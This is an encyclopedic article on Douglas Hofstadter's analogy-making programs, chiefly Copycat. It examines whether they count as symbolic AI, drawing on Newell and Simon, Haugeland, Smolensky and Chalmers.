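# Hofstadter's Analogy-Making Programs and the Dispute over Whether They Were Symbolic AI

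## Background: Hofstadter's research group and the AI of its time

Copycat is a computer program that solves small analogy puzzles made of letters. Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, then his doctoral student, developed it between 1983 and 1990. It is the best known of a family of programs that Hofstadter and his students wrote to model how people see one situation as like another. Their Fluid Analogies Research Group (FARG) summarized its work in the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview*, which lists eleven of these programs. The group's members presented them as a break with the usual practice of artificial intelligence (AI), in which a program reasons by manipulating symbols. Some readers disagree and class Copycat with the programs that Hofstadter wanted to get away from.

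The group uses the word "analogy" more broadly than most people do. Its overview describes a continuous scale that runs from recognising the colour red, through recognising breakfast on a countertop, to recognising the irony of a surgeon dying of a disease she had often cured in others. At every point on the scale, the group holds, the mind links what is in front of it to something already in memory. The group calls the upper part of the scale "high-level perception" and avoids the phrase "analogical reasoning" because it does not think the process is reasoning. It also does not call its work AI research, although Hofstadter did in the early years. Its aim is to understand people, so it can welcome a clumsy, confused mistake by one of its programs.

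### From number sequences to Copycat

Hofstadter took a doctorate in physics in 1975 and joined the computer science department of Indiana University, in Bloomington, in 1977. Michael Swaine, a computer journalist with a recent master's degree from the department, sat in on Hofstadter's first class there. In *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a magazine column about the group's book of the same name, Swaine (1995) remembers a thick photocopied manuscript with no page numbers, which Hofstadter had been sending to publishers without success. He also remembers page after page of puzzles, many of them visual analogies. The manuscript became *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, machines and self-reference that won a Pulitzer Prize. One chapter proposed a network of linked concepts like the one Copycat later used.

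The first research problem was number sequences. Hofstadter asked the students in his first AI course, and himself, to write a program that could find the rule behind a sequence from its opening terms. Some sequences were easy (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4), and others required real mathematical knowledge. He mainly wanted a program that approached the problem as he did, wrong turns included, rather than the best possible sequence solver. He relied on introspection to work out how he approached it.

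Hofstadter knew a great deal about numbers and at first put much of that knowledge into the program, such as the fact that 27 is a cube. According to Swaine, he later decided that the more the program relied on such facts, the less it had to do with general intelligence. Swaine calls this mistake the "expert-systems trap", after programs that try to match a specialist by storing a large stock of the specialist's knowledge. It shaped the work that followed. Hofstadter started again with sequences that need almost no mathematics but do need to be seen in the right way. One example from the group's overview begins 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2. It looks random until it is divided into threes, which shows the numbers 1, 2, 3, each with a 2 on either side. Marsha Meredith, one of Hofstadter's students, wrote the program for this new version, Seek-Whence, in a project that ran from 1981 to 1986.

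Jumbo (1981–1983), developed alongside it, worked on the newspaper puzzle in which the player unscrambles about six letters to make a word. The program used information about which clusters of consonants and vowels are normal in English to assemble strings that could pass for English words, but it had no dictionary to check whether they were real. Hofstadter left the dictionary out so that the program would have to judge its progress by how well the pieces fit together. In Jumbo, he also first tried out the mechanism of many tiny, randomly chosen steps that Copycat later used.

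Hofstadter then spent a sabbatical year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the AI laboratory of Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. There he met Mitchell and, in January 1984, issued the memo that proposed Copycat. The memo, *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984), set out the letter puzzles, described Jumbo, and followed one puzzle from beginning to end as he imagined the finished program might handle it, though most of what he described did not yet run.

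Later that year he moved to the University of Michigan, where the group took the name FARG. Its work had begun some years earlier in Indiana, and he returned there in 1988. Mitchell completed a doctoral thesis on Copycat in 1990 and turned it into a book, *Analogy-Making as Perception*, in 1993. *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, published in 1995, collects the group's articles with new prefaces by Hofstadter. A short Indiana University Bloomington web page on the book credits it to Hofstadter and the students who built the programs. Much of the later argument about the group refers to this book.

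### The letter-string puzzle

Copycat works on one type of question, in which a string of letters has been changed and the solver has to change a different string "in the same way". The standard example is "If abc changes to abd, how does ijk change in the same way?" The 1995 book has a chapter with the same main title as the memo, *The Copycat Project*. In it, Hofstadter and Mitchell discuss four answers, each based on a different reading of what happened to abc.

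| Answer | Reading of the change from abc to abd |
|---|---|
| ijl | Replace the rightmost letter by the next letter of the alphabet |
| ijd | Replace the rightmost letter by d |
| ijk | Replace every c by d (ijk has no c, so it stays as it is) |
| abd | Replace the whole string by abd |

All four readings fit the example, so logic alone does not favor one. Yet almost everyone answers ijl, and Hofstadter and Mitchell report that even the people who suggest the other three find them less convincing. In the 1984 memo, Hofstadter used pqr in place of ijk and found the same preference, for pqs, though he noted that some intelligent people choose pqd. He also avoided beginning the question with "if the c changes to a d", because that would tell the solver how to look at the change, and finding a way to look at it is the whole task.

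The favourite reading carries over easily to ijk. Suppose instead that aabc changes to aabd, and the string to change is ijkk. Taken literally, "replace the rightmost letter by the next one" gives ijkl, which most people find crude because the two k's look like a unit. Changing both gives ijll. This answer replaces the idea of a letter with the related idea of a group of letters, and Hofstadter calls such a replacement a "slippage". Some people also notice that aabc has a doubled letter at the other end. If the aa corresponds to the kk, then the c corresponds to the i, and the second string seems to run backwards. Then "rightmost" slips to "leftmost", "next letter" slips to "previous letter", and the answer is hjkk. According to Hofstadter and Mitchell, this is the most common answer among people who consciously try to take both doubled letters into account.

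The memo gives a long series of such cases, including xyz, where the usual rule fails because the group's alphabet stops at z and does not wrap around to a. Hofstadter used them to argue that no single fixed rule, however elaborate, would always give the answer people prefer.

The group calls a deliberately tiny subject area like this one a microdomain. It used one because real situations involve a great deal of specific knowledge, which hides the general ability the group wanted to study. Hofstadter compared the letter strings to the ideal gas of physics, which does not occur in nature but shows the main properties of real gases in a pure form.

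Copycat has no information about the shapes or sounds of letters, about vowels and consonants, or about the words that a string might spell. It also has no arithmetic, so a puzzle may depend on u coming immediately after t but not on t coming eleven places after i. The few relations that remain are meant to stand for others. Hofstadter and Mitchell describe "successor" as an idealised version of any relation between two different things, such as "parent of" or "friend of". The design does not establish that the ability used on letter strings is the one used in the rest of life. The memo describes the belief that mental mechanisms show up especially clearly in such a domain as an "article of faith".

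### Symbolic AI and connectionism

When Hofstadter wrote the memo, most AI was symbolic. A symbolic program represents knowledge as discrete tokens, which it can combine into larger expressions much as words combine into sentences. It reasons by applying explicit procedures to those expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defended this picture as a theory of the human mind, said its basic idea was that the computing relevant to cognition "involves operations on symbols".

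One analogy program of the time was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner published in 1989. A user gives SME two descriptions written as logical statements. One might state that the sun attracts the planet, and the other that the nucleus attracts the electron. The program pairs items from the two descriptions by fixed rules, such as matching relations that have the same name. It then assembles the pairs into consistent sets, in which no item has more than one partner, and scores each set, favoring systems of connected relations over isolated ones. It can use the best match to infer something missing from one description, such as a cause for the electron's motion around the nucleus.

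Connectionism, which grew quickly during the 1980s, models thought with networks of simple units. The units pass activation to one another along connections of different strengths, some of which excite the receiving unit and some of which inhibit it. In the typical case Smolensky (1988) describes, the user sets the activation of the input units to numbers that encode the problem, activation spreads through the network, and the numbers on the output units encode the answer. The connection strengths usually come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to connectionism as an account of the mind, but they agreed that its new idea was that a system could behave intelligently without storing or operating on structured symbolic expressions.

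ACME, which Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard also published in 1989, brought some of this to analogy. It starts from the same sort of ready-made descriptions as SME, then creates a node for each possible pairing, such as sun with nucleus or sun with electron. Nodes for compatible pairings excite each other, and nodes for rival pairings inhibit each other. Activation spreads until the network settles, and the most active nodes make up the analogy. Unlike a typical network, ACME builds its connections afresh for each problem instead of learning them. It still shows the difference in style, because it never compares finished candidate analogies to choose one.

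### Where people have put Copycat

Hofstadter and Mitchell call their program's architecture "neither symbolic nor connectionist". They say they did not intend a hybrid, though they grant that some people might see it as one. They place the program somewhere between the two extremes and argue that this middle ground is currently the most useful level for studying fluid thinking. The overview of the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition puts more emphasis on the group's rejection of the idea of thinking as precise rules for manipulating meaning-bearing symbols.

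Others have classified Copycat differently, including people from inside the group. French (2002), *The Computational Modeling of Analogy-Making*, lists it among the hybrids; Robert French had written one of Copycat's sister programs as Hofstadter's doctoral student. More surprisingly, Mitchell's own later review, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), discusses Copycat next to SME in a section headed "Symbolic Methods", though the same section describes the design behind it as combining symbolic elements with "subsymbolic" ones, which are processes below the level of whole concepts. In online arguments about modern AI, some people also group Hofstadter's approach with "good old-fashioned AI", a common and sometimes unfriendly name for the symbolic tradition.

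These people mostly agree about what the program does. They disagree, or seem to, because "symbolic" can refer to several different features of a program. It may mean that a programmer named the program's concepts and put them in as separate items. Copycat has about 60 such concepts, including "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite". The word may instead mean that the program reaches its conclusions by applying explicit rules to such items. A list of concepts then settles very little, because the question is how the program arrives at an answer. Hofstadter and Mitchell describe Copycat's answers as the statistical outcome of a great many small computational actions. In current debates, "symbolic" often just means "not learned from data", and the question is then where the program's knowledge came from, however it reasons.

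ACME, like Copycat, has been classified in different ways. French calls it connectionist, using the word broadly to cover anything with nodes and spreading activation, while Mitchell calls it a hybrid of symbolic and connectionist methods.

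## What "symbolic" and "GOFAI" mean

Much of the vocabulary for classifying these programs comes from a 1975 lecture by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a 1985 book by John Haugeland, and papers by Paul Smolensky (1988) and David Chalmers (1992). Newell and Simon define a kind of machine, and Haugeland describes a theory of the mind. Smolensky and Chalmers are mainly concerned with the level at which a program computes.

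### Physical symbol systems

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon define symbols as physical patterns. Symbols can occur together in a larger structure, called an expression, where they are physically related, for example by being side by side. A physical symbol system is a machine with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so its collection of expressions changes as the processes run.

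*Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) gives an example in the style of LISP, a programming language for manipulating symbols. An expression for a circus might contain the number of performers (23), the elephant's name (CLYDE) and the location (BIG-TOP). The symbol CLYDE can also appear in another expression, such as one stating that Clyde is an elephant.

So far a symbol could be a meaningless mark, as in a Turing machine, the imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, works through one that adds 2 and 3. Its tape starts with two 1s, a blank and three 1s. The machine fills the blank with a 1, moves to the end of the row and erases one 1, which leaves five. Its rules deal with one mark at a time and contain nothing about numbers.

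Newell and Simon wanted symbols to do more than this, so they added designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. Newell and Simon trace designation in computing to 1956, when programmers began to build lists whose entries were the addresses of other lists.

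The physical symbol system hypothesis is the claim that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organized further to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon present this as an empirical claim that could be false. They compare it to the germ theory of disease, which gave doctors a kind of cause to look for but did not guarantee that they would always find one.

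As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, Newell and Simon point to twenty years of programs that could play games, solve puzzles and schedule work. To argue that symbol systems are also necessary, they draw on psychology. For instance, they took many of the ideas in their General Problem Solver (GPS) from records of people thinking aloud as they worked on a problem. They also argue that nobody had a worked-out rival explanation of intelligence. That argument is much weaker now, because trained neural networks do a great deal that a reader in 1976 would have called intelligent.

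Whether a neural network is a physical symbol system depends on how loosely one reads the definition. Rutgers' *Lecture 2 Quotes*, a set of university notes, reads it very loosely. It argues that the definition doesn't require symbols to be discrete. The patterns could represent quantities and the processes could update them by mathematical equations, in which case a neural network would seem to qualify. This is a fair reading of the definition alone, but it fits less well with the rest of the lecture, where the model is LISP and any symbol can stand for any expression. It also doesn't help much in classifying programs, because nearly all of them would qualify.

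Newell and Simon say that their symbol system closely resembles any general-purpose computer. But programs for every theory of the mind run on such computers, including simulations of neural networks, so the fact that Copycat runs on one doesn't show whether it is symbolic.

Newell and Simon have a separate hypothesis that symbol systems solve problems by "heuristic search", which means generating symbol structures and modifying them until one passes the test for a solution. Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program designed to reach an answer of the form X = E can subtract the unwanted CX from both sides, then subtract B and divide by A − C. Each step reduces a difference between the current expression and the desired one, a method they call means-ends analysis. Because real machines have limited resources, Newell and Simon treat them as doing one thing at a time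 and always having to decide what to do next. A program could build and modify expressions without working in this way.

### Haugeland's GOFAI

The American philosopher John Haugeland used the name "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. John McCarthy, who created LISP and was one of AI's founders, copied several of the book's central passages into his draft *Review of John Haugeland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987). In these passages, Haugeland says that GOFAI rests on a particular theory of thought, which he traces to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that reasoning is computation. He also describes a long tradition in Western philosophy that takes thinking to be the rational manipulation of mental symbols. These symbols need not resemble English words, but they must combine into larger structures whose meaning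 depends on the parts, and the meanings of the basic symbols are arbitrary.

A program can be full of symbols without being GOFAI in this sense. Software that sorts a mailing list manipulates names and addresses, but nobody offers it as a theory of thinking. Haugeland excludes even commercial expert systems, because they are not meant to develop or apply psychological principles. Many people would now give expert systems as the standard example of GOFAI, so everyday usage differs greatly from Haugeland's. His reason for excluding them does not apply to Copycat, which Hofstadter's group built to study people. If Copycat is not GOFAI, it must be because it is not based on the view that thinking is rational symbol manipulation, which Hofstadter rejects.

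Within two years of the book's publication, McCarthy, one of the best-known researchers in symbolic AI, objected that its account of GOFAI misdescribed his field. He called the book excellent and praised its fairness, but wrote that Haugeland had "got the *Very Idea* wrong". McCarthy saw AI as a branch of computer science that studies how machines can achieve goals with limited information and computing power. In his view, it needs only the claim that computation can produce intelligent behavior, and how far human intelligence is digital is a question for psychologists and physiologists. He suggested that hormones might affect people's thinking in a way that is not digital. He also criticized the book for ignoring mathematical logic, which he considered essential for giving a machine facts about the world that it could later use for unforeseen purposes.

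Defenders of symbolic AI have also complained that critics attack a cruder position than the one Newell and Simon held. A common criticism is that a program's symbols have no connection to the world. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom the Rutgers notes quote, replied that designation already assumes that the system can perceive objects and act on them where necessary. He is right about the definition, but actual programs did not necessarily meet it. SME, for instance, has no access to the sun or to an atom, only to the statements about them that a user supplies. The notes similarly distinguish Newell and Simon's abstract definition from the narrower way in which AI researchers typically used symbols. Some of what looks like caricature may therefore be accurate criticism of the programs people wrote.

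### Symbolic and subsymbolic levels

Smolensky uses "symbolic paradigm" for the approach to the mind that he finds in Newell, Simon, Fodor and Pylyshyn. In this approach, the symbols that the program manipulates also refer to roughly what a person would consciously have in mind when describing the task. Smolensky therefore calls this the "conceptual level".

Smolensky thinks the symbolic approach suits some kinds of thinking quite well. A beginner in physics who has learned a rule in words and applies it step by step is doing something much like running a program. He disagrees with the traditional account of intuition, in which he includes perception, fluent speech and nearly all skilled performance. That account assumed that experts and native speakers unconsciously follow the same sort of rules. Smolensky proposes instead that intuition runs on a connectionist network, where a concept is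 a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many such patterns. On this view, exact laws hold only for the units, at what he calls the "subconceptual level", and a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true.

One of his examples is David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 network, which turns English verbs into their past tenses. People describe the task using words such as "go" and "went", but the network represents "go" as a pattern over many fine-grained features of sound, such as whether a rounded sound comes between a front one and a back one.

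Smolensky rejects a simpler kind of network, in which each unit stands for one concept and the connections reflect how closely the concepts are associated. He allows that it might explain how quickly people name words, but does not think it has the power to answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

Chalmers, a philosopher then working at Hofstadter's research center in Indiana, kept the idea of levels but dropped the requirement that the system be a connectionist network. He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that no program could understand anything merely by manipulating symbols. Chalmers points out that "symbol" can mean two things in this argument. It can mean a computational token, which the program handles as a single unit whether or not it stands for anything, or a representation, which does stand for something. In a symbolic system, the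 tokens are also the representations. For example, the program moves ELEPHANT around as a unit, and ELEPHANT also represents elephants. In a subsymbolic system, the program computes on items smaller than the ones that carry meaning.

A computer stores ELEPHANT as a string of bits, and no single bit means anything. Chalmers argues that this does not make every program subsymbolic, because the bits always move together and have no separate effects. Any other string would work equally well as a label. In the kind of network he has in mind, each unit in the pattern for "elephant" has its own effects, and swapping that pattern with the one for "dog" would stop the system from working properly. He adds that a system is not truly subsymbolic if someone can redescribe the whole process as computation on symbols at a higher level.

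On this definition, even a neural network is symbolic if it has one unit for each concept. A program that is not a neural network can be subsymbolic, and Chalmers mentions Mitchell and Hofstadter's model in passing as an example. People can disagree about how to apply his definition, because he counts something as a representation if we interpret it as having meaning, and two people may interpret different parts of the same program.

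### Four tests

These sources do not give one definition of "symbolic" that everyone could apply to Copycat. They do suggest several questions that are worth asking separately:

1. Structure: does the program build discrete structures whose parts it can recombine?
2. Level: are the items it computes on the same items that carry meaning?
3. Control: does it think by explicit reasoning or search under central control?
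4. Origin: did people write its knowledge by hand?

A "yes" on any of these tests is a reason to call the program symbolic. The structure test comes from Newell and Simon, but adds a requirement of discreteness because almost everything would pass without it. The level test comes from Chalmers. The control test draws on Newell and Simon's account of search and on Haugeland's idea of thinking as rational manipulation.

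The origin test is a weaker basis for calling a system "symbolic". Newell and Simon do not say that a person must write a system's expressions, and Chalmers's definition does not mention learning. Smolensky says that much of connectionism's appeal comes from networks that adjust their own connection strengths, but his definition also covers networks that never learn. The test is useful mainly because current debates often depend on it.

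Three systems from outside Hofstadter's group show how the tests work. The first is the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote in the mid-1950s to prove theorems in formal logic. The second is Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. The third is Hearsay II, a speech-understanding program from the 1970s that later influenced Copycat's design.

| System | Structure | Level | Control | Origin |
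|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past-tense network | No | No, for words | No | Partly |
| Hearsay II | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |

The Logic Theorist is one of the clearest examples of symbolic AI. It stores formulas as structures of symbols and manipulates those symbols directly. To prove a theorem, it searches for steps that connect the theorem to formulas already accepted. Its designers supplied both the axioms and the methods.

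Two of the answers need qualification for the past-tense network. No unit stands for "go", so the network is subsymbolic at the level of words. But its input and output units stand for features of sound that a linguist could name, and someone interested in sounds could reasonably say that those units carry meaning. The answer about origin is also mixed, because training set the connection strengths but Rumelhart and McClelland chose the sound features. Smolensky says that modelers usually borrow such features from existing theories and adapt them in a somewhat ad hoc way. A "learned" system can therefore contain a fair amount of human analysis.

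The "no" for structure would also be wrong for some networks. Chalmers cites several works from around 1990, including his own, in which networks represented how the parts of a structure fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized connectionism for lacking this ability.

Newell and Simon describe the Hearsay system, in which separate processes search in parallel for speech sounds, words, grammatical structure and meaning. Each process puts its guesses on a shared "blackboard" that the others can read. A guess about grammar can then rule out words that another process would otherwise consider. The guesses are discrete and combine into larger ones. The program works directly on units that carry meaning, such as the guess that a stretch of sound is a certain word. The answer is therefore "yes" for structure and level, and mostly "yes" for origin, since the builders supplied knowledge such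 as the vocabulary and the grammar.

Control is harder to judge. Hearsay searches, and Newell and Simon discuss it as a way to make search more effective. But no single chain of reasoning leads from the sound to the sentence, and what happens next depends on what the processes have found so far. Hearsay II did have some central control, in the form of a scheduler that chose which waiting process to run. Someone who thinks of symbolic AI as step-by-step deduction could easily decide that Hearsay II isn't symbolic, even though it is full of named, handwritten items.

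Learning and search can also occur in the same program. Arthur Samuel's 1950s checkers player looked ahead through possible moves and judged the resulting positions with a formula that combined features such as the number of kings and control of the center. The program learned how much weight to give each feature by replaying master games, but people supplied the features. McCarthy uses the program to show the limits of this kind of learning. One king can trap two opposing pieces against the edge of the board, which may decide the game some 30 moves later. Human players learn this as they play. Samuel's program could not learn it, because the idea did not fit into its formula and the result lay too far ahead for its search to find.

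ACME is also a mixed case. It is symbolic by Chalmers's definition because each of its nodes has a meaning of its own. But it has no central reasoner, which gives French good reason to call it connectionist. Mitchell's term "hybrid" covers both facts but doesn't specify which of ACME's features are symbolic and which are connectionist.

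## Hofstadter's argument that thought is not symbol manipulation

The reasoning behind the group's programs goes back to an Indiana University technical report that Hofstadter wrote shortly before he proposed Copycat. In *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation*, Hofstadter (1982) argued that the computing in a mind happens below the level of thoughts, not among the thoughts themselves. "Subcognition" is his word for the many small, unconscious events that he believed give rise to thoughts.

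He later reprinted the paper in his collection *Metamagical Themas* under the title "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream". George Boole was a mathematician who published a book on logic called *The Laws of Thought* in 1854. The dream is the hope that logic, or something like it, gives the rules people think by.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's thoughts show regularities. Most people who see abc change to abd will change ijk to ijl, for instance.
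2. These regularities emerge from a great many small events, none of which is itself a thought.
3. A program with the regularities written directly into it copies only the surface of thinking, and this makes it rigid.
4. AI researchers should therefore write programs at the level of the small events and let the regularities emerge.

A traffic jam shows what "emerge" means here. A jam can move backward along a road while every car in it moves forward, and no driver follows a rule about jams. Someone could measure many jams and write a program that shows a jam as a block sliding backward at the average speed. The program would look right until a lane closed, when the programmer would have to add a rule for closed lanes. A program that simulated the individual drivers might handle the closed lane without an added rule.

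Hofstadter thought symbolic AI only moved inert symbols around. A programmer who writes the rule "replace the rightmost letter by the next one" needs an extra clause for ijkk, because it ends in a double letter, and another for xyz, because no letter follows z. He thought the rule summarizes the answers people give in easy cases but has little to do with how they reach them.

### Ants and active symbols

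Hofstadter had already illustrated the second premise in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In *Ant Fugue*, one of the book's dialogues, an Anteater works as a surgeon for ant colonies. One of his friends, Aunt Hillary, is a colony. They converse in writing. He draws trails in moist ground with a stick, the ants follow them, and new trails form, which he reads as her reply. Achilles, another character, concludes that the colony must contain some amazingly smart ants. The Anteater answers that every ant is "as dumb as can be". The Tortoise compares the ants to neurons, since nobody thinks single neurons must be intelligent for a person to hold an intelligent conversation.

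The Anteater also eats ants, and sees no conflict between this and his friendship with Aunt Hillary, the colony. He eats individual ants, not colonies, and says the colony benefits. Aunt Hillary can survive the loss of many ants because her identity lies in how the colony is organized.

Hofstadter puts intermediate levels between the ants and the conversation. Ants form temporary teams, which he calls signals, and the signals make up larger teams, which he calls symbols. He pictures the brain the same way, with neurons in place of ants. Mitchell quotes his description of the brain's symbols as active groups of neurons that store information and exchange it with other such groups. The word "active" distinguishes these symbols from letters on a page, which do nothing until someone reads them.

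The LISP symbol CLYDE, from Chalmers's circus example, is passive in this sense. It stays in its list until a program looks it up, copies it or compares it with another symbol. An active symbol for Clyde would be a pattern of brain activity that, once triggered, might trigger the patterns for elephants, circuses and peanuts. The thinking would consist of this triggering, without a separate program to look anything up.

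Hofstadter kept the word "symbol" but changed its meaning at a time when the older meaning was central to the field. Indiana University's *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition* reproduces extracts from a 1980 paper in which Newell called the physical symbol system the most fundamental contribution so far of AI and computer science to cognitive science. Two years later Hofstadter argued that minds do not manipulate symbols, though he also held that minds are full of them. These claims are consistent because, in Chalmers's terms, Hofstadter's symbols are representations, since they stand for things, but not computational tokens, since nothing moves them around as units.

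Hofstadter's use of the word "symbol" has confused the discussion ever since. Mind Matters (2019) describes his model of the mind as a stack of hardware and software levels with "symbol processing" at the top. In *Chapter Two* of a book about the mind-body problem, Horgan summarizes Hofstadter's view of minds as "symbol-processing strange loops", where a strange loop is a system that refers back to itself across levels. Both descriptions are fair to someone who knows Hofstadter's special sense of "symbol", but other readers could easily mistake them for Newell and Simon's theory and conclude that he belonged to the tradition he was attacking. He still called the brain's mental structures symbols in his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, which Scientific American reviewed in *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*.

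Mitchell stretches the term further by calling the activated concepts in Copycat "active symbols." They are active in that they trigger other activity, but each is a single item that a programmer named and wrote into the program, whereas a symbol in the ant colony is made of many smaller things.

### Emergence and exact rules

Newell and Simon could have accepted the second premise without giving up much, because a higher level can emerge from a lower one and still follow exact rules. Their symbol systems run on computers, where a LISP expression about elephants also depends on a huge number of small electrical events, none of which is about elephants. A programmer can still work out exactly what the LISP program will do without knowing anything about the circuits.

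Hofstadter's argument therefore depends on whether thoughts, like operations in LISP, can be explained without referring to the level below. If they can, exact rules for thoughts exist, and a symbolic program could follow them. For his argument to hold, details of the small events at that lower level must sometimes decide which thought comes next. Smolensky later made much the same claim about intuition, holding that descriptions in terms of concepts are only approximately true.

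*Ant Fugue* hints at this. The Anteater likes to guess how a half-formed trail will continue, and he is wrong more often than right, although he has known Aunt Hillary for years. But Hofstadter made Aunt Hillary up, and real ant colonies do not hold conversations. The dialogue shows that an intelligent whole with unintelligent parts is a coherent idea, but it cannot show that human thoughts lack exact rules.

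Real evidence is harder to interpret. People disagree about letter-string puzzles, which could happen because lower-level processes affect their thinking. But symbolic programs would also disagree if they had different stored knowledge, and a single program would give varying answers if it sometimes chose at random. Some human thinking also seems nearly independent of lower-level processes. A pupil doing long division follows rules that a program can copy exactly. Hofstadter could correctly reply that the pupil still has to recognize a badly written 7, which no such rule covers, but a model of long division can leave out the handwriting and lose very little. His argument is more convincing for thinking that consists mostly of recognition, which is the kind his group studied.

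In *Book Review*, a review of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Davis found the book's account of how thoughts relate to the brain incomplete. In his reading, Hofstadter treats the brain as something like a formal system, in which hidden hardware follows strict rules and informal thoughts "float" on top of it. Davis objected that the floating is only a metaphor and that Hofstadter does not explain how concepts emerge from a brain state that is not conceptual.

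The objection was a good one in 1979, when Hofstadter had few working programs to point to. Jumbo, Seek-Whence and Copycat can be seen as attempts to answer it, since each needed a definite mechanism connecting the small events to the result. Davis instead followed the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in suggesting that thoughts might be analogous to spoken sentences, which are related to one another and to their contexts. Adopting this view would have brought Hofstadter closer to the symbolic tradition, in which thoughts have parts that combine much as words do.

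### Why symbolic programs were rigid

The third premise is about programs, so the history of AI bears on it directly. Fritz Machlup and Una Mansfield included Hofstadter's paper in their 1983 collection, *The Study of Information*. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983), in the same volume, is a history of the field's disputes rather than a reply to Hofstadter. Newell warns that he took part in many of these disputes and is a partisan in some, but several of his observations bear on Hofstadter's argument.

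By Newell's account, logic began as a description of thought but soon became a tool for studying the foundations of mathematics. He dates the end of this change to Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), long before AI began. He and Simon had drawn their ideas about problem solving largely from people thinking aloud. A symbolic researcher could reasonably say that the Boolean dream in Hofstadter's later title did not describe symbolic AI.

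That description would have fit some people in AI quite well, though. Newell writes that in the late 1960s many expected any general AI system to be built around a theorem-proving engine. Researchers would store the system's knowledge as a large set of logical statements, from which the engine would derive new ones. Within a few years it was clear that these systems could do only trivial tasks. The engine treated all statements alike, whatever their subject, researchers had no way to direct how it approached a problem, and the number of possible derivations exploded.

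That is a fair example of rigidity, but symbolic researchers explained it differently. One group said programmers should write knowledge as procedures, so that each piece included instructions for its use. Minsky said the units of knowledge were too small. He proposed storing knowledge in "frames", large bundles of connected facts about a familiar kind of thing or situation, and by 1980 many researchers had taken up the idea. Minsky and Hofstadter were dissatisfied with similar programs, but Minsky moved to larger units of knowledge, while Hofstadter moved to events smaller than a thought.

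Hofstadter could say that procedures and frames only added detail to the surface, but the failures of the 1970s do not show whether programs were rigid because they worked at the wrong level or because they knew too little. The premise is also incomplete because small events do not guarantee flexibility, and a programmer who chooses the wrong ones will get incoherent behavior.

### Emergent behavior in symbolic programs

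In the weak sense that simple steps add up to something nobody wrote down, emergent behavior is common in symbolic AI and not unique to Hofstadter's programs. The Logic Theorist's proofs, for example, appeared nowhere in its code. They came from many applications of simple methods, and its designers could not have listed them beforehand.

Hofstadter had a stronger idea in mind, that the individual steps are not reasoning and that reasoning appears only when enough of them have taken place. Hearsay II comes closer to this because its interpretation of a sentence results from a few dozen specialized processes reacting to one another. Newell reports that researchers began to compare such systems to a scientific community, in which people publish and criticize one another's results and no one is in charge of the conclusion.

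Newell nevertheless calls the individual processes in Hearsay II "fundamentally symbolic". Each of them worked with guesses about things like words and grammar. His description and Hofstadter's can both be right about such a program, because Newell is describing the parts and Hofstadter is describing how the result comes about. So Hofstadter cannot show that a program is not symbolic just by showing that its answers emerge. He must also show that the parts are below the level of thought. His 1984 memo promised that Copycat would depend on the "statistically emergent properties" of its codelets, small pieces of code that interact partly at random. That phrase describes how the answers come about, but not what kind of thing a codelet is.

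### Why he stopped above neurons

If thoughts emerge from a lower level, and programs should model that level, it is not obvious how far down they should go. Signals in the brain emerge from neurons, and neurons are made of molecules. Hofstadter's programs contain nothing that corresponds to a neuron, and he had several reasons for this.

Among other things, Hofstadter wanted an explanation of thought that people could understand. Mind Matters quotes a passage near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in which he considers a fully reductionist account of the brain and says it would be incomprehensible. Davis quotes the description Hofstadter wanted instead, one that connects neural activity to signals and signals to symbols. Someone who recorded the path of every ant in Aunt Hillary, the book's ant colony, would have a complete record of a conversation but would not know what it was about.

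Another reason is that thinking may not require neurons. Davis picks out two questions from the book. The first is how the firing of neurons gives rise to active symbols, and the second is whether one can describe the activity of symbols without mentioning neurons. Hofstadter hoped the answer to the second was yes. If it is, something other than a brain, such as a computer, could in principle think. Neurons would then be one way to produce the right kind of activity, and a modeler could use another.

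This is in slight tension with the rest of his argument. He needs thoughts to be impossible to model without the processes beneath them, but he also needs some level between thoughts and neurons that can be modeled without the neurons. Both could be true. The pressure of a gas depends a great deal on how its molecules collide and hardly at all on their internal structure. But he would have to find such a level in the mind by trial and error, because emergence is equally compatible with any level below thoughts.

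There were also practical grounds. Newell describes an "immense gulf" between psychology and the biology of the brain, and says that each new attempt to bridge it had so far disappointed people. Even the new connectionists of about 1980 did not claim to model neurons. According to Newell, the nodes of their networks corresponded to physiological subsystems that were mostly unspecified. They and Hofstadter were making different guesses about an intermediate level.

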